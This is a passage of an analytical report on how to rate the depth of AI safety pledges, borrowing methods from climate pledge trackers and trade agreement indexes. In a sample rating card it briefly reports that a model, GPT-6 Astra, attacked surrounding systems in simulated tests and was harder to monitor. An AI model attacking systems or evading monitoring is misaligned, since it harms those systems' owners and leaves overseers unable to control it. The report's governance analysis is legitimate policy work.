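Meta made the broadest objection when it refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on external testing. The Act requires developers to test their models but mentions independent external testing only as an option, while the Code generally requires it. The Commission can reply that the Code is optional and that Meta may show compliance in another way. Meta must still meet its obligations under the Act, but it gave up the more predictable treatment that signatories receive.

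Google signed the Code but warned that the rules could slow European AI development, delay approvals and expose trade secrets. The Code addresses some of these concerns. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from public summaries, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before a release, but it must submit its report on time. Preparing the reports is still a burden, particularly for smaller companies, which may include less detail.

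xAI accepted the safety chapter but said that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Its partial signature suggests that the safety provisions were not the main obstacle, at least for xAI.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline, but the incentives were strong enough that a signature is weak evidence that a company would have made the same promises without the Act.

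Other critics think the rules require too little proof. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce the Code fully. They warned that its most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about computing use and test results.

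## What can climate pledge ratings teach?

With most climate pledges, as with AI pledges, whoever makes the promise decides how hard it will be to keep. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state writes its own plan for limiting emissions. Companies that promise "net zero" (no emissions beyond what they offset or remove from the air) choose their own dates and methods. Analysts have rated such promises since at least 2009.

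Climate Action Tracker rates national governments, Net Zero Tracker checks what thousands of pledges contain, and the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor grades a few large companies in detail. The NewClimate Institute, a German research organization, helps run all three, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

### Rating states against a temperature goal

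In 2009 Climate Action Tracker rated only governments' targets, comparing them with each country's fair share of the global effort, as Climate Action Tracker's *Redefining climate action* recalls. It now rates policies too, because a target doesn't show where a country's emissions are heading. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* sets out the current method:

1. Analysts estimate what the country will emit if its government fully carries out its current policies.
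2. They compare policies and targets with two benchmarks. A modelled domestic pathway shows how far emissions within the country would fall if the world limited warming to 1.5°C at the lowest total cost. A fair share is what the country owes in view of its responsibility and means, including help for poorer countries.
3. They place each element in one of five categories, from "Critically insufficient" to "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible".
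4. They average the ratings for targets, then average the result with the rating for policies. A country that falls between two categories gets the poorer one.

Suppose a rich country's domestic target and policies are both rated "Almost sufficient", but its fair share target is rated "Highly insufficient", even after analysts take its climate finance into account. (The numbering of the categories, from 0 for the worst to 4 for the best, is invented for this example.) The two targets average (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Averaging that with 3 for policies gives 2.5, halfway between "Insufficient" and "Almost sufficient", so the country is rated "Insufficient" overall.

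A government's net zero target doesn't count toward this result, because Climate Action Tracker thinks near-term efforts will decide whether governments meet their long-term goals. AI raters could adopt the same rule. A developer's promise about how it will handle superintelligence shouldn't raise its grade for how it handles its current models.

Climate Action Tracker can also express its ratings of individual elements in degrees of warming. If every country followed the approach of a country rated "Insufficient", the world would warm by 2 to 3°C. This works because emissions from different countries add up, and scientists can estimate how much warming the total will cause.

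### Checking for features, or grading the substance

Net Zero Tracker covers far more pledges by looking at each one less closely. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) counted at least 1,935 countries, regions, cities and companies with net zero targets, out of more than 4,000 it assessed. Net Zero Tracker's *Methodology* (2024) explains that trained volunteers follow a codebook and search public documents for any of eleven terms, such as "carbon neutral". If they find one, they record the features of the target. The website then shows some of these as traffic lights, which work like this for companies:

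| Feature | Green | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | Meets all four conditions in the codebook | Meets at least one | No known plan |
| Reporting | At least once a year | Less often | No known reporting |
| Carbon credits | Company rules them out | Company sets conditions on their use | No conditions, or no mention |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Full coverage | Partial coverage | No coverage, or no mention |

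Google, for example, has promised net zero by 2030, supported by a 50 percent cut in emissions across its value chain from 2019 levels. Under these rules it should get green for annual reporting and for covering suppliers and customers. It plans to offset its remaining emissions, so it would get orange for carbon credits if it sets conditions on them and red if it doesn't. These ratings are this report's own, and Net Zero Tracker's may differ.

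A second coder checks every entry, and in an earlier version of the tracker the two coders' results matched in 94 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues' coders agreed on only 75.6 percent of their judgments about the White House pledge, some of which called for more interpretation. But the figures aren't strictly comparable, because a coder checking someone else's entry may be inclined to accept it.

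Net Zero Tracker warns that many green lights don't necessarily mean a good target. A company could have a detailed plan and annual reports for a target that requires very little.

The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor tries to judge that substance. It has covered 55 companies in four editions, according to NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026). *Corporate Climate Responsibility* (Day, Hans and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method. Analysts grade each company separately on transparency (whether it discloses enough for others to understand its approach) and integrity (whether the approach is credible and thorough). The five grades are High, Reasonable, Moderate, Poor and Very poor.

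Each headline grade combines four parts. Emission targets count for 40 percent, and so do practical changes such as running data centres on renewable electricity. The company's emissions reporting and its responsibility for remaining emissions count for 10 percent each. Analysts grade actual progress separately, so a good year can't raise a company's grade for a weak target.

Day, Mooldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025*, applied the method to five technology companies. The integrity grade for Apple's targets shows the arithmetic. Targets up to 2030 count for half of this grade, those for 2031 to 2040 for 30 percent, and later ones for 20 percent. Apple got Moderate for 2030, Very poor for the following decade, for which it has no target, and Reasonable for the long term. If Very poor is worth 0 and High is worth 4, the result is:

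0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6

The nearest grade is Moderate (2), which is what Apple got.

Google's grade took more judgment. Day and colleagues rated its 2030 target "Unclear" and gave it Very poor for both later periods because it had no targets for them. They graded its targets Poor overall. "Unclear" can't be averaged with Very poor, but the method leaves every final grade to expert judgment. Google still got Moderate for the integrity of its whole strategy. Its plan to run on carbon-free electricity every hour of the day by 2030, which they considered industry-leading, presumably helped.

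The 2030 target was unclear partly because of how companies count emissions from electricity. Under market-based accounting, a company can buy renewable electricity certificates and report lower emissions even if the local grid still burns coal to supply it. Google said it had matched all its electricity use with renewable energy each year since 2017, but only 64 percent of its electricity in 2023 was carbon-free when counted hour by hour. Its electricity emissions, calculated from the average emissions of the local grids, rose from 5.12 million tonnes in 2019 to 9.25 million in 2023.

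None of the 20 companies in the 2025 edition, which covered four industries, was rated even Reasonable, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). Other raters judged the technology companies much more favorably. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks companies' targets against climate goals, and the financial data firm MSCI expresses its ratings as degrees of warming.

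| Company | Integrity of targets (Monitor) | SBTi | MSCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Very poor | Commitment removed | 2.6°C |
| Apple | Moderate | Near-term target fits 1.5°C | 1.7°C |
| Google | Poor | Has committed to set a target | 1.4°C |
| Meta | Very poor | Near-term target fits 1.5°C | 1.3°C |
| Microsoft | Poor | Near-term target fits 1.5°C | 1.4°C |

Meta got the best result of the five from MSCI and shared the worst from the Monitor. Day and colleagues blame the SBTi's acceptance of weak renewable energy certificates and its failure to review old approvals as emissions rise. They couldn't explain MSCI's figures because MSCI doesn't disclose enough about its method. Day and colleagues are a party to the disagreement, but they publish their criteria and reasons, so readers can check where they differ from the SBTi. These raters shared a unit, tonnes of emissions, and still reached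 opposite conclusions about the same company. AI raters have no such unit, so they should expect at least as much disagreement.

### What most climate initiatives left out

*Transnational Climate Governance Initiatives* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2017) examined 109 cross-border climate initiatives, including some by companies, cities and nonprofits. It checked whether each had a target for cutting emissions, incentives to make the cuts, a defined baseline, and a procedure for monitoring, reporting and verification.

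About half of the initiatives met none of these criteria, and fewer than 15 percent (at most 16 of the 109) met three or more. Many existed only for networking. Businesses generally started initiatives to cut emissions only in response to existing regulation, while local governments and nonprofits sometimes tried to go beyond it. Michaelowa and Michaelowa concluded that the initiatives could not be expected to make up for states' inadequate pledges.

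The same four criteria can be adapted loosely to AI:

| Criterion | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | No | Partly: companies set their own thresholds | Partly: companies set their own measurable tiers |
| Incentive | No | No | Yes: fines, and more predictable enforcement for signatories |
| Baseline | No | No | No |
| Monitoring, reporting and verification | Reporting only | Reporting only | Yes |

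A strict coder would give both voluntary pledges zero out of four, which would put them with the weaker half of the climate initiatives. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that initiatives met more criteria when governments or international organizations helped organize them. Governments organized both AI pledges, so their involvement evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger design.

The lack of a baseline in all three columns matters most for depth. But even a pledge with a baseline may require nothing, because its drafters can choose a convenient one.

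### Targets that cost nothing

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the emissions of industrialized countries for 2008 to 2012. Russia and Ukraine each accepted a limit equal to their 1990 emissions. Their economies had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, and by 1997 both were emitting far less than in 1990, so they could meet their limits without making any cuts.

Critics called the unused allowance "hot air". The protocol let countries trade allowances, so Russia or Ukraine could sell the surplus to a country that wanted to emit more, without any new cut in emissions. On the scales used here, the two countries' limits would score near the top for legal force and precision, but 0 for effective cost. The generous terms had a purpose, since the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia once the United States had refused to ratify it. Negotiators may have to accept a shallow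 promise from one party to get any agreement, but a rater should still record it as shallow.

An inflated forecast can produce the same result. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and would realistically emit 120 million by 2030. Its government publishes a "business as usual" forecast of 160 million and promises to stay 25 percent below it. The target is then 120 million tonnes, which is what the country would have emitted anyway. Under the realistic forecast, the same promise would have meant a limit of 90 million.

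The choice of base year can also make a company's target look more ambitious. Meta promised that by 2031 it would cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by 42 percent from 2021 levels, and hold those of its suppliers and customers at 2021 levels. Day and colleagues calculated that these targets would let its total emissions rise 12 percent above their 2019 level, even without market-based accounting. The same targets look like a cut of 37 percent when measured from 2023. Benchmarks for the technology sector call for a cut of at least 40 percent from 2019.

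An AI developer could inflate a baseline too. It might promise that its next model will help with cyberattacks half as often as it did before any safety training. Every major developer does some safety training, so the company could keep this promise while doing less than usual. A baseline taken from the previous model's results on the same test would be harder to manipulate.

Climate Action Tracker's policy projections suggest a good defence against inflated baselines. Independent analysts can estimate what a country will emit under existing policies, then subtract its target from that estimate to measure the target's depth. Suppose they project 90 million tonnes in 2030, the target is 80 million, and the 1.5°C pathway allows 50 million. The target would require an extra cut of 10 million tonnes but would still be 30 million tonnes above the pathway. As with company baselines, analysts have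 to make the projection before the government begins to act on the pledge.

### What carries over to AI

Like climate raters, raters of AI commitments can assess a promise separately from the plan to carry it out and from the company's conduct. Climate Action Tracker (2024) treats ambition and credibility as separate elements of a good national plan, with finance and fairness as another. Microsoft's one-sentence promise to pause development is more ambitious than Amazon's three pages on security, but it comes with less detail about how the company would keep it. A single grade for each framework would hide this difference.

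Net Zero Tracker's way of scoring omissions would also work for AI pledges. A company that doesn't mention carbon credits gets the same red light as one that plans to use them without conditions, so it gains nothing by leaving the subject out. Under a similar rule, an AI framework that didn't say who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold would get the lowest score for independence. That score would apply only to the document, since the company's practice might be better.

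The SBTi can also remove unfinished promises from its public dashboard, which is a useful sanction. Amazon had said it would support its net zero pledge with detailed targets in 2022. The SBTi removed Amazon's commitment from the dashboard in 2024, and Amazon still had not provided the targets by April 2025. The UK government, by contrast, has kept every Seoul signatory on its list, including those that never published a safety framework. Marking the missing frameworks on that list would take almost no effort.

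Climate pledge ratings rely on a common unit, and this is the main feature that doesn't carry over to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so analysts can add up emissions and divide the necessary cuts among countries. AI risk can't be added up this way. If nine developers are careful and the tenth releases a model that helps someone cause a pandemic, the average level of care is irrelevant. The computing used to train a model is measurable, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

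AI also has no agreed inventories or shared goal. States report their emissions under common rules, and most have accepted the Paris temperature goal. No developer publishes a comparable account of the risks its models create, and governments haven't agreed on how much of that risk is tolerable.

Climate raters themselves have begun to rely less on emissions as a common unit. Day and colleagues concluded that emission targets no longer work as the only measure of a technology company's strategy, and recommended adding targets for specific changes, such as the share of electricity that is renewable hour by hour. They preferred shares to totals because a total such as Amazon's promise of 100,000 electric delivery vehicles by 2030 could be a large or small part of the fleet, depending on how much the company grows.

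AI companies could set targets of this kind without any agreed measure of risk. They could promise to have outsiders test a certain share of major models before release, to monitor a certain share of their internal AI use, or to publish a safety report within a set number of days. Companies could still meet these targets with superficial tests, so someone would have to check the quality of the tests as well as how many were done.

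### A sample rating card

The card below applies the climate pledge rating method to OpenAI's Seoul promise to halt a model with intolerable risks, looking only at cyberattacks. The scores run from 0 to 4 and are this reference's own unchecked reading. "Cannot fill" follows the Monitor's practice of withholding a grade where no benchmark exists, as it did for companies' efforts to make their hardware last longer.

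| Box on a climate card | Entry for OpenAI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | No agreed measure of the risk from its models | Cannot fill |
| Level the target allows | A description of dangerous capabilities, with no figure for the risk that may remain | Cannot fill |
| Fit with a shared goal | No international limit on tolerable risk | Cannot fill |
| Fair share | No agreed way to divide the effort among developers | Cannot fill |
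| Forecast without the pledge | No published plan for that case | Cannot fill |
| Credibility of the plan | Defined capability levels and required safeguards, but no pass mark or outside judge | 2 |
| Interim steps | Safeguards required at the "High" level, before a model becomes "Critical" | 3 |
| Transparency | Published framework, test results and reasons for release | 3 |
| Conduct | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and paused some training, but outsiders can't confirm how much | Unclear |
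| Trend | Astra attacked surrounding systems less than its predecessor in simulated tests, but was harder to monitor | Mixed |

A climate rater would use the five boxes that cannot be filled to judge whether the target is demanding enough. Averaging the three numerical scores would give OpenAI a respectable 2.7 out of 4, but all three are based entirely on what the company has written and published.

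Outsiders could fill some of the gaps. The assessors that OpenAI engaged in November 2026 could fill in the conduct box if they can see its records from August. Governments could fill in the box for a shared goal by agreeing on the common thresholds that 27 nations said in Seoul they would work on. Before negotiating its next pledge, a developer could give a government institute its testing and security plans. Those plans would provide a baseline for the forecast box, though the institute would need to check that the company hadn't understated them.

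Until then, effective cost is the best substitute for the missing ambition ratings, because it requires no agreement on how much risk the world should accept.

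## Can the separate scores be combined into one measure of depth?

Someone rating AI commitments could average the scores for each provision into a single number, as Climate Action Tracker averages its ratings into one grade per country. That number would be easy to publish and compare. But the ranking can depend on how the rater combines the scores, and only one of the scores, effective cost, comes close to measuring depth.

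Three provisions from the two pledges show how much the method matters. The newcomer in the table is a hypothetical company that had published little about its models and had no safety framework when it signed. The table uses the midpoint where the score for effective cost is a range, and the expected cost for the halt clause.

| Provision | Legal force | Force of wording | Precision | Delegation | Effective cost: OpenAI | Effective cost: newcomer | Verifiability |
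|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: public reporting | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Seoul: publish a framework | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Seoul: halt a model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule is to average the scores. Another is to take the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so one zero makes the result zero. A rater could also use only the lowest score.

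If delegation is included, the geometric mean and the lowest score are 0 for all three provisions, and for every other provision in the two pledges. These zeros reflect the lack of any outside authority, but they don't help compare the provisions. The figures below therefore exclude delegation. This doesn't change the order of the averages, because all three provisions have the same delegation score.

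For OpenAI's promise to publish a framework, the arithmetic is:

average = (1 + 4 + 3 + 0.5 + 3) / 5 = 2.30

geometric mean = (1 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 × 3)^(1/5) = 18^(1/5) ≈ 1.78

lowest score = 0.5

| Company and rule | Publish a framework | Public reporting | Halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: average | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI: geometric mean | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.15 |
| OpenAI: lowest score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
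| Newcomer: average | 2.50 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Newcomer: geometric mean | 2.22 | 2.10 | 1.15 |
| Newcomer: lowest score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For OpenAI, the framework ranks first under the average, but public reporting ranks first under the other two rules. For the newcomer, the framework ranks first or ties for first under every rule.

The rules differ in whether a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Suppose OpenAI would certainly have kept its framework without the Seoul pledge, so that promising one had an effective cost of 0. The average would still be 2.20, because the promise is firm, fairly precise and easy to check, but the geometric mean and the lowest score would both be 0. A measure of depth should be 0 in this case, since the promise would have changed nothing.

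Each rule also makes an assumption about the scales. An average treats every one-point step as equally important, so changing "should" to "will" counts as much as moving from work a company can easily absorb to work that delays a product. The geometric mean treats a 4 as twice a 2, although the scores only put levels in order. Taking the lowest score assumes only that a 1 on one scale is about as weak as a 1 on another. But it ignores the other scores, so a voluntary provision with a legal force of 1 can never score above 1.

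Multiplying the scores is easier to justify than averaging them, because the expected change from a pledge is roughly its effective cost times the chance that the company keeps it. Firm wording and easy checking might raise that chance, so the formula could include them. But an analyst would need data on how much they raise it, which the scores don't provide.

### How much the weights matter

A rater who cares most about depth could give effective cost more weight in the average. If the other four measures share the remaining weight equally, OpenAI's public reporting scores higher than its framework once effective cost has more than a third of the total weight. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, public reporting comes first in exactly one third of them.

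No choice of weights can reverse the newcomer's order, because the framework scores at least as high as public reporting on every measure, and public reporting scores higher than the halt clause on all but legal force, where they tie. That makes the ranking much more trustworthy than one that depends on the weights, though the scores themselves could still be wrong. A one-point error in any score moves the average by 0.2, which is enough to erase the framework's lead over public reporting for either company. It would take about five such errors, all in the same direction, to bring the halt clause level with public reporting.

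The halt clause comes last partly because these figures use its expected cost. Using its cost when triggered (3.5, the midpoint of 3 to 4) raises its average from 1.30 to 1.90. For the newcomer, it still ranks last with equal weights, even though it could cost a company a major product and the other two, public reporting and the framework, are promises to publish documents. It overtakes public reporting when effective cost has more than 33 percent of the weight, and the framework at about 38 percent. It comes first in only one sixth of all possible sets of weights.

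Weights can also enter a score without anyone choosing them. Wang and colleagues used seven indicators for public reporting and two for third-party reporting of flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Giving the eight commitments equal weight would lower the companies' average score from 53 to about 49 percent.

Abbott and colleagues faced the same problem when they arranged legal forms in a table, from hard law at the top to anarchy at the bottom. They gave obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, but warned readers to take the table "indicatively, not as a strict ordering". For example, they thought it unhelpful to insist that Agenda 21, a detailed but non-binding UN plan on the environment, was more legalized than the binding but vague Vienna ozone convention. They also thought it reasonable to rank the Helsinki Final Act above an arrangement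 that their table lists higher.

Their warning matters particularly for AI pledges because these belong near the bottom of the table, where Abbott and colleagues found the order least clear. All three provisions in the comparison score the same on legal force and delegation, so a rater using only the three dimensions of legalization would have to separate them by precision, which has the least weight, or by the force of their wording.

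The importance of one dimension can also depend on another. Abbott and colleagues considered many vague rules virtually equal to precise ones when a court or regulator could interpret them, as with the original European rules on competition. A fixed weight for precision would penalize those rules as heavily as a vague company pledge that no outsider can interpret.

### How trade researchers built a depth index

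Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014) show in *The design of international trade agreements* what a serious attempt at a single measure requires. They identified 733 preferential trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 and found the full texts of 587. Two people independently coded more than 100 items in each agreement, and a referee resolved their disagreements. Cohen's kappa was above 0.75 for nearly all the items, compared with an estimated 0.51 for the study of the White House commitments.

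They adopted the definition of depth from Downs and colleagues and measured it in two ways. The first is a count from 0 to 7. An agreement gets one point if it aims to remove all tariffs, with limited exceptions, and one for each of six other areas in which it has a substantive provision: services, investment, standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. A statement that the parties would like to open their services markets earns no point.

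Thirteen agreements, all from 2000 or later, got the full seven points. The 1985 agreement between the United States and Israel got four, and two that Venezuela signed with Paraguay and Uruguay in 2008 got none.

The second method treats depth as a hidden trait that makes an agreement more likely to contain each of 48 items. It resembles the way an exam can estimate ability from right and wrong answers, taking into account that some questions are harder. In this kind of model, the probability that agreement i contains item j is:

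P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (depth of agreement i − difficulty of item j)))

The value *a* describes how sharply an item separates deep agreements from shallow ones. In the standard version, the Rasch model, *a* is the same for every item, but Dür and colleagues describe their items as differing in *a*. A computer then finds the values that best fit the pattern of items across all the agreements.

The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.90, so the simple count captured most of what the more complicated model found. A third method, based on factor analysis, correlated less closely with them (0.64 and 0.63). The choice of method made some difference even with hundreds of texts and careful coding.

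Both measures describe what an agreement covers. They don't include a separate baseline for each country, so a state that had already opened its public contracts to foreign firms gets the same point as one that had to change its laws. But Dür and colleagues could test whether the count was useful by comparing it with trade. After controlling for factors such as the size of the economies and the distance between them, they found that deep agreements increased trade much more than shallow ones. Among agreements at least 15 years old, deep ones raised trade by 106 percent in the long term. For AI safety, no one yet measures a comparable outcome every year for every signatory.

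Suppose a simple count for AI pledges covered seven items: red-teaming, weight security, third-party reporting of flaws, marking of AI-made content, public reporting, risk thresholds and a promise to halt. The White House pledge would get five points and the Seoul pledge seven. But for the ten companies that signed both, five of the seven Seoul points repeat promises they had already made.

The hidden-trait method needs many more pledges than exist. A generous count, including the EU Code and the Chinese commitments, gives about ten. If three of the ten contained a particular item, the 95 percent confidence interval for that item's frequency would run from about 7 to 65 percent. With the same share of 587 agreements, it would run from 26 to 34 percent. An item that appeared in all ten pledges, or in none, would not help rank them. AI pledges are also partly copied from one another, so ten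 of them contain less information than ten independent texts would.

Company safety frameworks are slightly more numerous, but there are still too few for the number of criteria. SaferAI scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, or more than five criteria per document. A statistical model could still rank them, but the ranking would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

Dür and colleagues also left clauses on flexibility and enforcement out of their measure of depth. *The politics of trade agreement design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) later found that deeper trade agreements tend to be more flexible, with some qualifications. The Seoul pledge likewise combines the promise to halt with the clause that lets a company's approach "evolve". If a single score added points for the promise and subtracted them for the clause, the pledge could score about the same as one with neither. The trade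 researchers avoid this problem by publishing separate indexes for depth and flexibility, which they still maintain in their online database, DESTA (2025).

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) use "depth" more broadly. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, they argue that depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are and whether anyone monitors them. Under that definition, a combined score would measure more of what counts as depth. But they also argue that treating depth as a single quantity is probably misleading when researchers ask whether deeper agreements attract fewer members, so the broader definition doesn't remove the case for separate scores.

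### When companies trade form for substance

A legally binding agreement can be shallower than a non-binding one. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes whether an agreement is legally binding, how much it demands, and how it provides for monitoring and responding to violations. Negotiators can trade one of these for another. A state that worries about breaking a binding promise may insist on an easier promise or weaker monitoring, and may accept a more ambitious target if the agreement has no legal force.

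A legally binding agreement can add little depth. In 2002, the United States and Russia signed a treaty to reduce their nuclear weapons. According to a White House fact sheet that Raustiala quotes, it codified deep reductions that the two presidents had already announced. If those plans are the baseline, the treaty required little additional change, although it made the plans harder to abandon. By contrast, the 1988 Basel Accord had no legal force, yet it set a specific minimum for the capital that international banks should hold.

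Averaging the scores can give very different promises the same result. An enforceable promise to change nothing could score 4 for legal force and 0 for effective cost, while an unenforceable promise to give up a major product could score 0 and 4, and both would average 2.

The trade-off between legal force and depth is a tendency, and AI governance provides evidence for and against it. California enforces companies' own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to promise less, as Raustiala's argument predicts. But the EU Code has more legal force than the Seoul pledge and is no shallower on the subjects compared. Companies negotiating a voluntary pledge can refuse to sign a stricter form unless they get something in return. They had less to bargain with over the Code because the EU had already adopted binding duties.

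Raustiala also left precision out of his analysis. He argued that precise rules aren't better in themselves, and that the value of precision depends heavily on which institutions exist to develop a vague standard later. A rater who agreed with him would drop precision from the five scores averaged above. For the newcomer, the order would stay the same, because the framework and public reporting score equally on precision.

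A single score also hides differences between signatories. Raustiala observes that powerful states can probably shape agreements to suit themselves, so a general estimate of depth usually understates what an agreement requires of weaker states and overstates what it requires of stronger ones. He adds that states are less likely to join when their own commitments would be especially deep. He considers assessing each state separately enormously complicated. Separate assessments are more manageable for the two AI pledges, which have 26 signatories between them, although companies' secrecy about their plans remains an obstacle.

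### The case for soft pledges

Someone might object that low scores make useful pledges look like failures. Two of the scholars behind the definition of legalization, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, argued that soft law is often the better choice. Soft law here means commitments that are weak in obligation, precision or delegation. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarize their reasons and those of other defenders:

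- **Cheaper bargaining.** States bargain longer and harder over promises that someone can enforce. The White House obtained its first AI pledge in under three months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.
- **Room to learn.** When nobody knows which methods work, a soft commitment is easier to revise. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities were at that stage in 2023.
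- **More ambition.** States may promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement.
- **More kinds of participants.** Companies and nonprofits can use soft commitments directly, while treaties are mainly for states.

These arguments are for soft commitments, which can be deep or shallow. If the argument about ambition is right, some soft commitments will be deeper than a binding agreement would have been. The separate scores can show this because a provision can get 1 for legal force and 4 for effective cost. A combined score would mark the provision down for being soft, and so would build in the assumption that Abbott and Snidal dispute.

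Their reasoning also suggests where soft commitments are a poor fit. States tend to choose hard law when cooperation is very valuable and cheating would be tempting and harmful. Among AI promises, the halt clause matches that description best. A promise to share safety research is better suited to a soft pledge, because a developer usually gains less by breaking it.

Shallow pledges can also have value that a depth score leaves out, such as giving critics a public text to cite or preparing the way for a law. These effects depend on what people do after the signing, so an analyst should record them separately.

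A pledge's effect is also different from whether its signatories kept it. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* treats compliance (whether conduct matches the rule) and effectiveness (whether the rule changed conduct) as separate scales. Suppose two developers would each normally give outside testers 10 days with a new model. One promises 10 days and provides them, so it complies without changing its conduct. The other promises 60 days and provides 40, which falls short of the pledge but gives testers 30 more days than they would normally get.

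| Developer | Extra days promised | Extra days provided | Kept its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | 50 | 30 | No |

If the second developer's pledge caused it to provide the extra time, that pledge was the more effective of the two, even though the developer broke it. A depth score covers only the first column of figures, so it doesn't show whether a developer kept its pledge, whether the extra work made anyone safer, or whether the government could have got a better deal.

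### A profile with ranges

For these reasons, a rater should publish a profile for each provision and type of signatory, with a range wherever reasonable coders or baselines would differ. This is how the Seoul halt clause would look for OpenAI, measured against its practice when it signed:

| Measure | Score or range | Main reason for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | 1 | None |
| Force of wording | 2–3 | Whether the condition depends on the company's own assessment |
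| Precision | 1–2 | How heavily to penalize thresholds that the company sets itself |
| Delegation | 0 | None |
| Effective cost: expected | 0–1 | How likely a model is to reach the threshold, and whether OpenAI would have halted anyway |
| Effective cost: if triggered | 3–4 | Whether OpenAI would have to delay the model or abandon it |
| Verifiability | 1–2 | Whether embedded assessors can see and report what the company concluded |

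The profile should also give the date, the version of the text, the baseline method and how closely the coders agreed before they discussed their scores. If only one coder has scored the provision, as here, the ranges are just that coder's estimate of where others might disagree.

For readers who still want a ranking, the safest method is to compare provisions for the same company by effective cost alone, and to call one deeper only when the ranges don't overlap. For the newcomer, the two publishing promises tie at 1 to 2. Neither is clearly deeper than the halt clause, whose expected cost is 0 to 1, because the ranges meet at 1. If a model triggered the halt clause, the clause's cost would be 3 to 4, making it clearly deeper than both promises.
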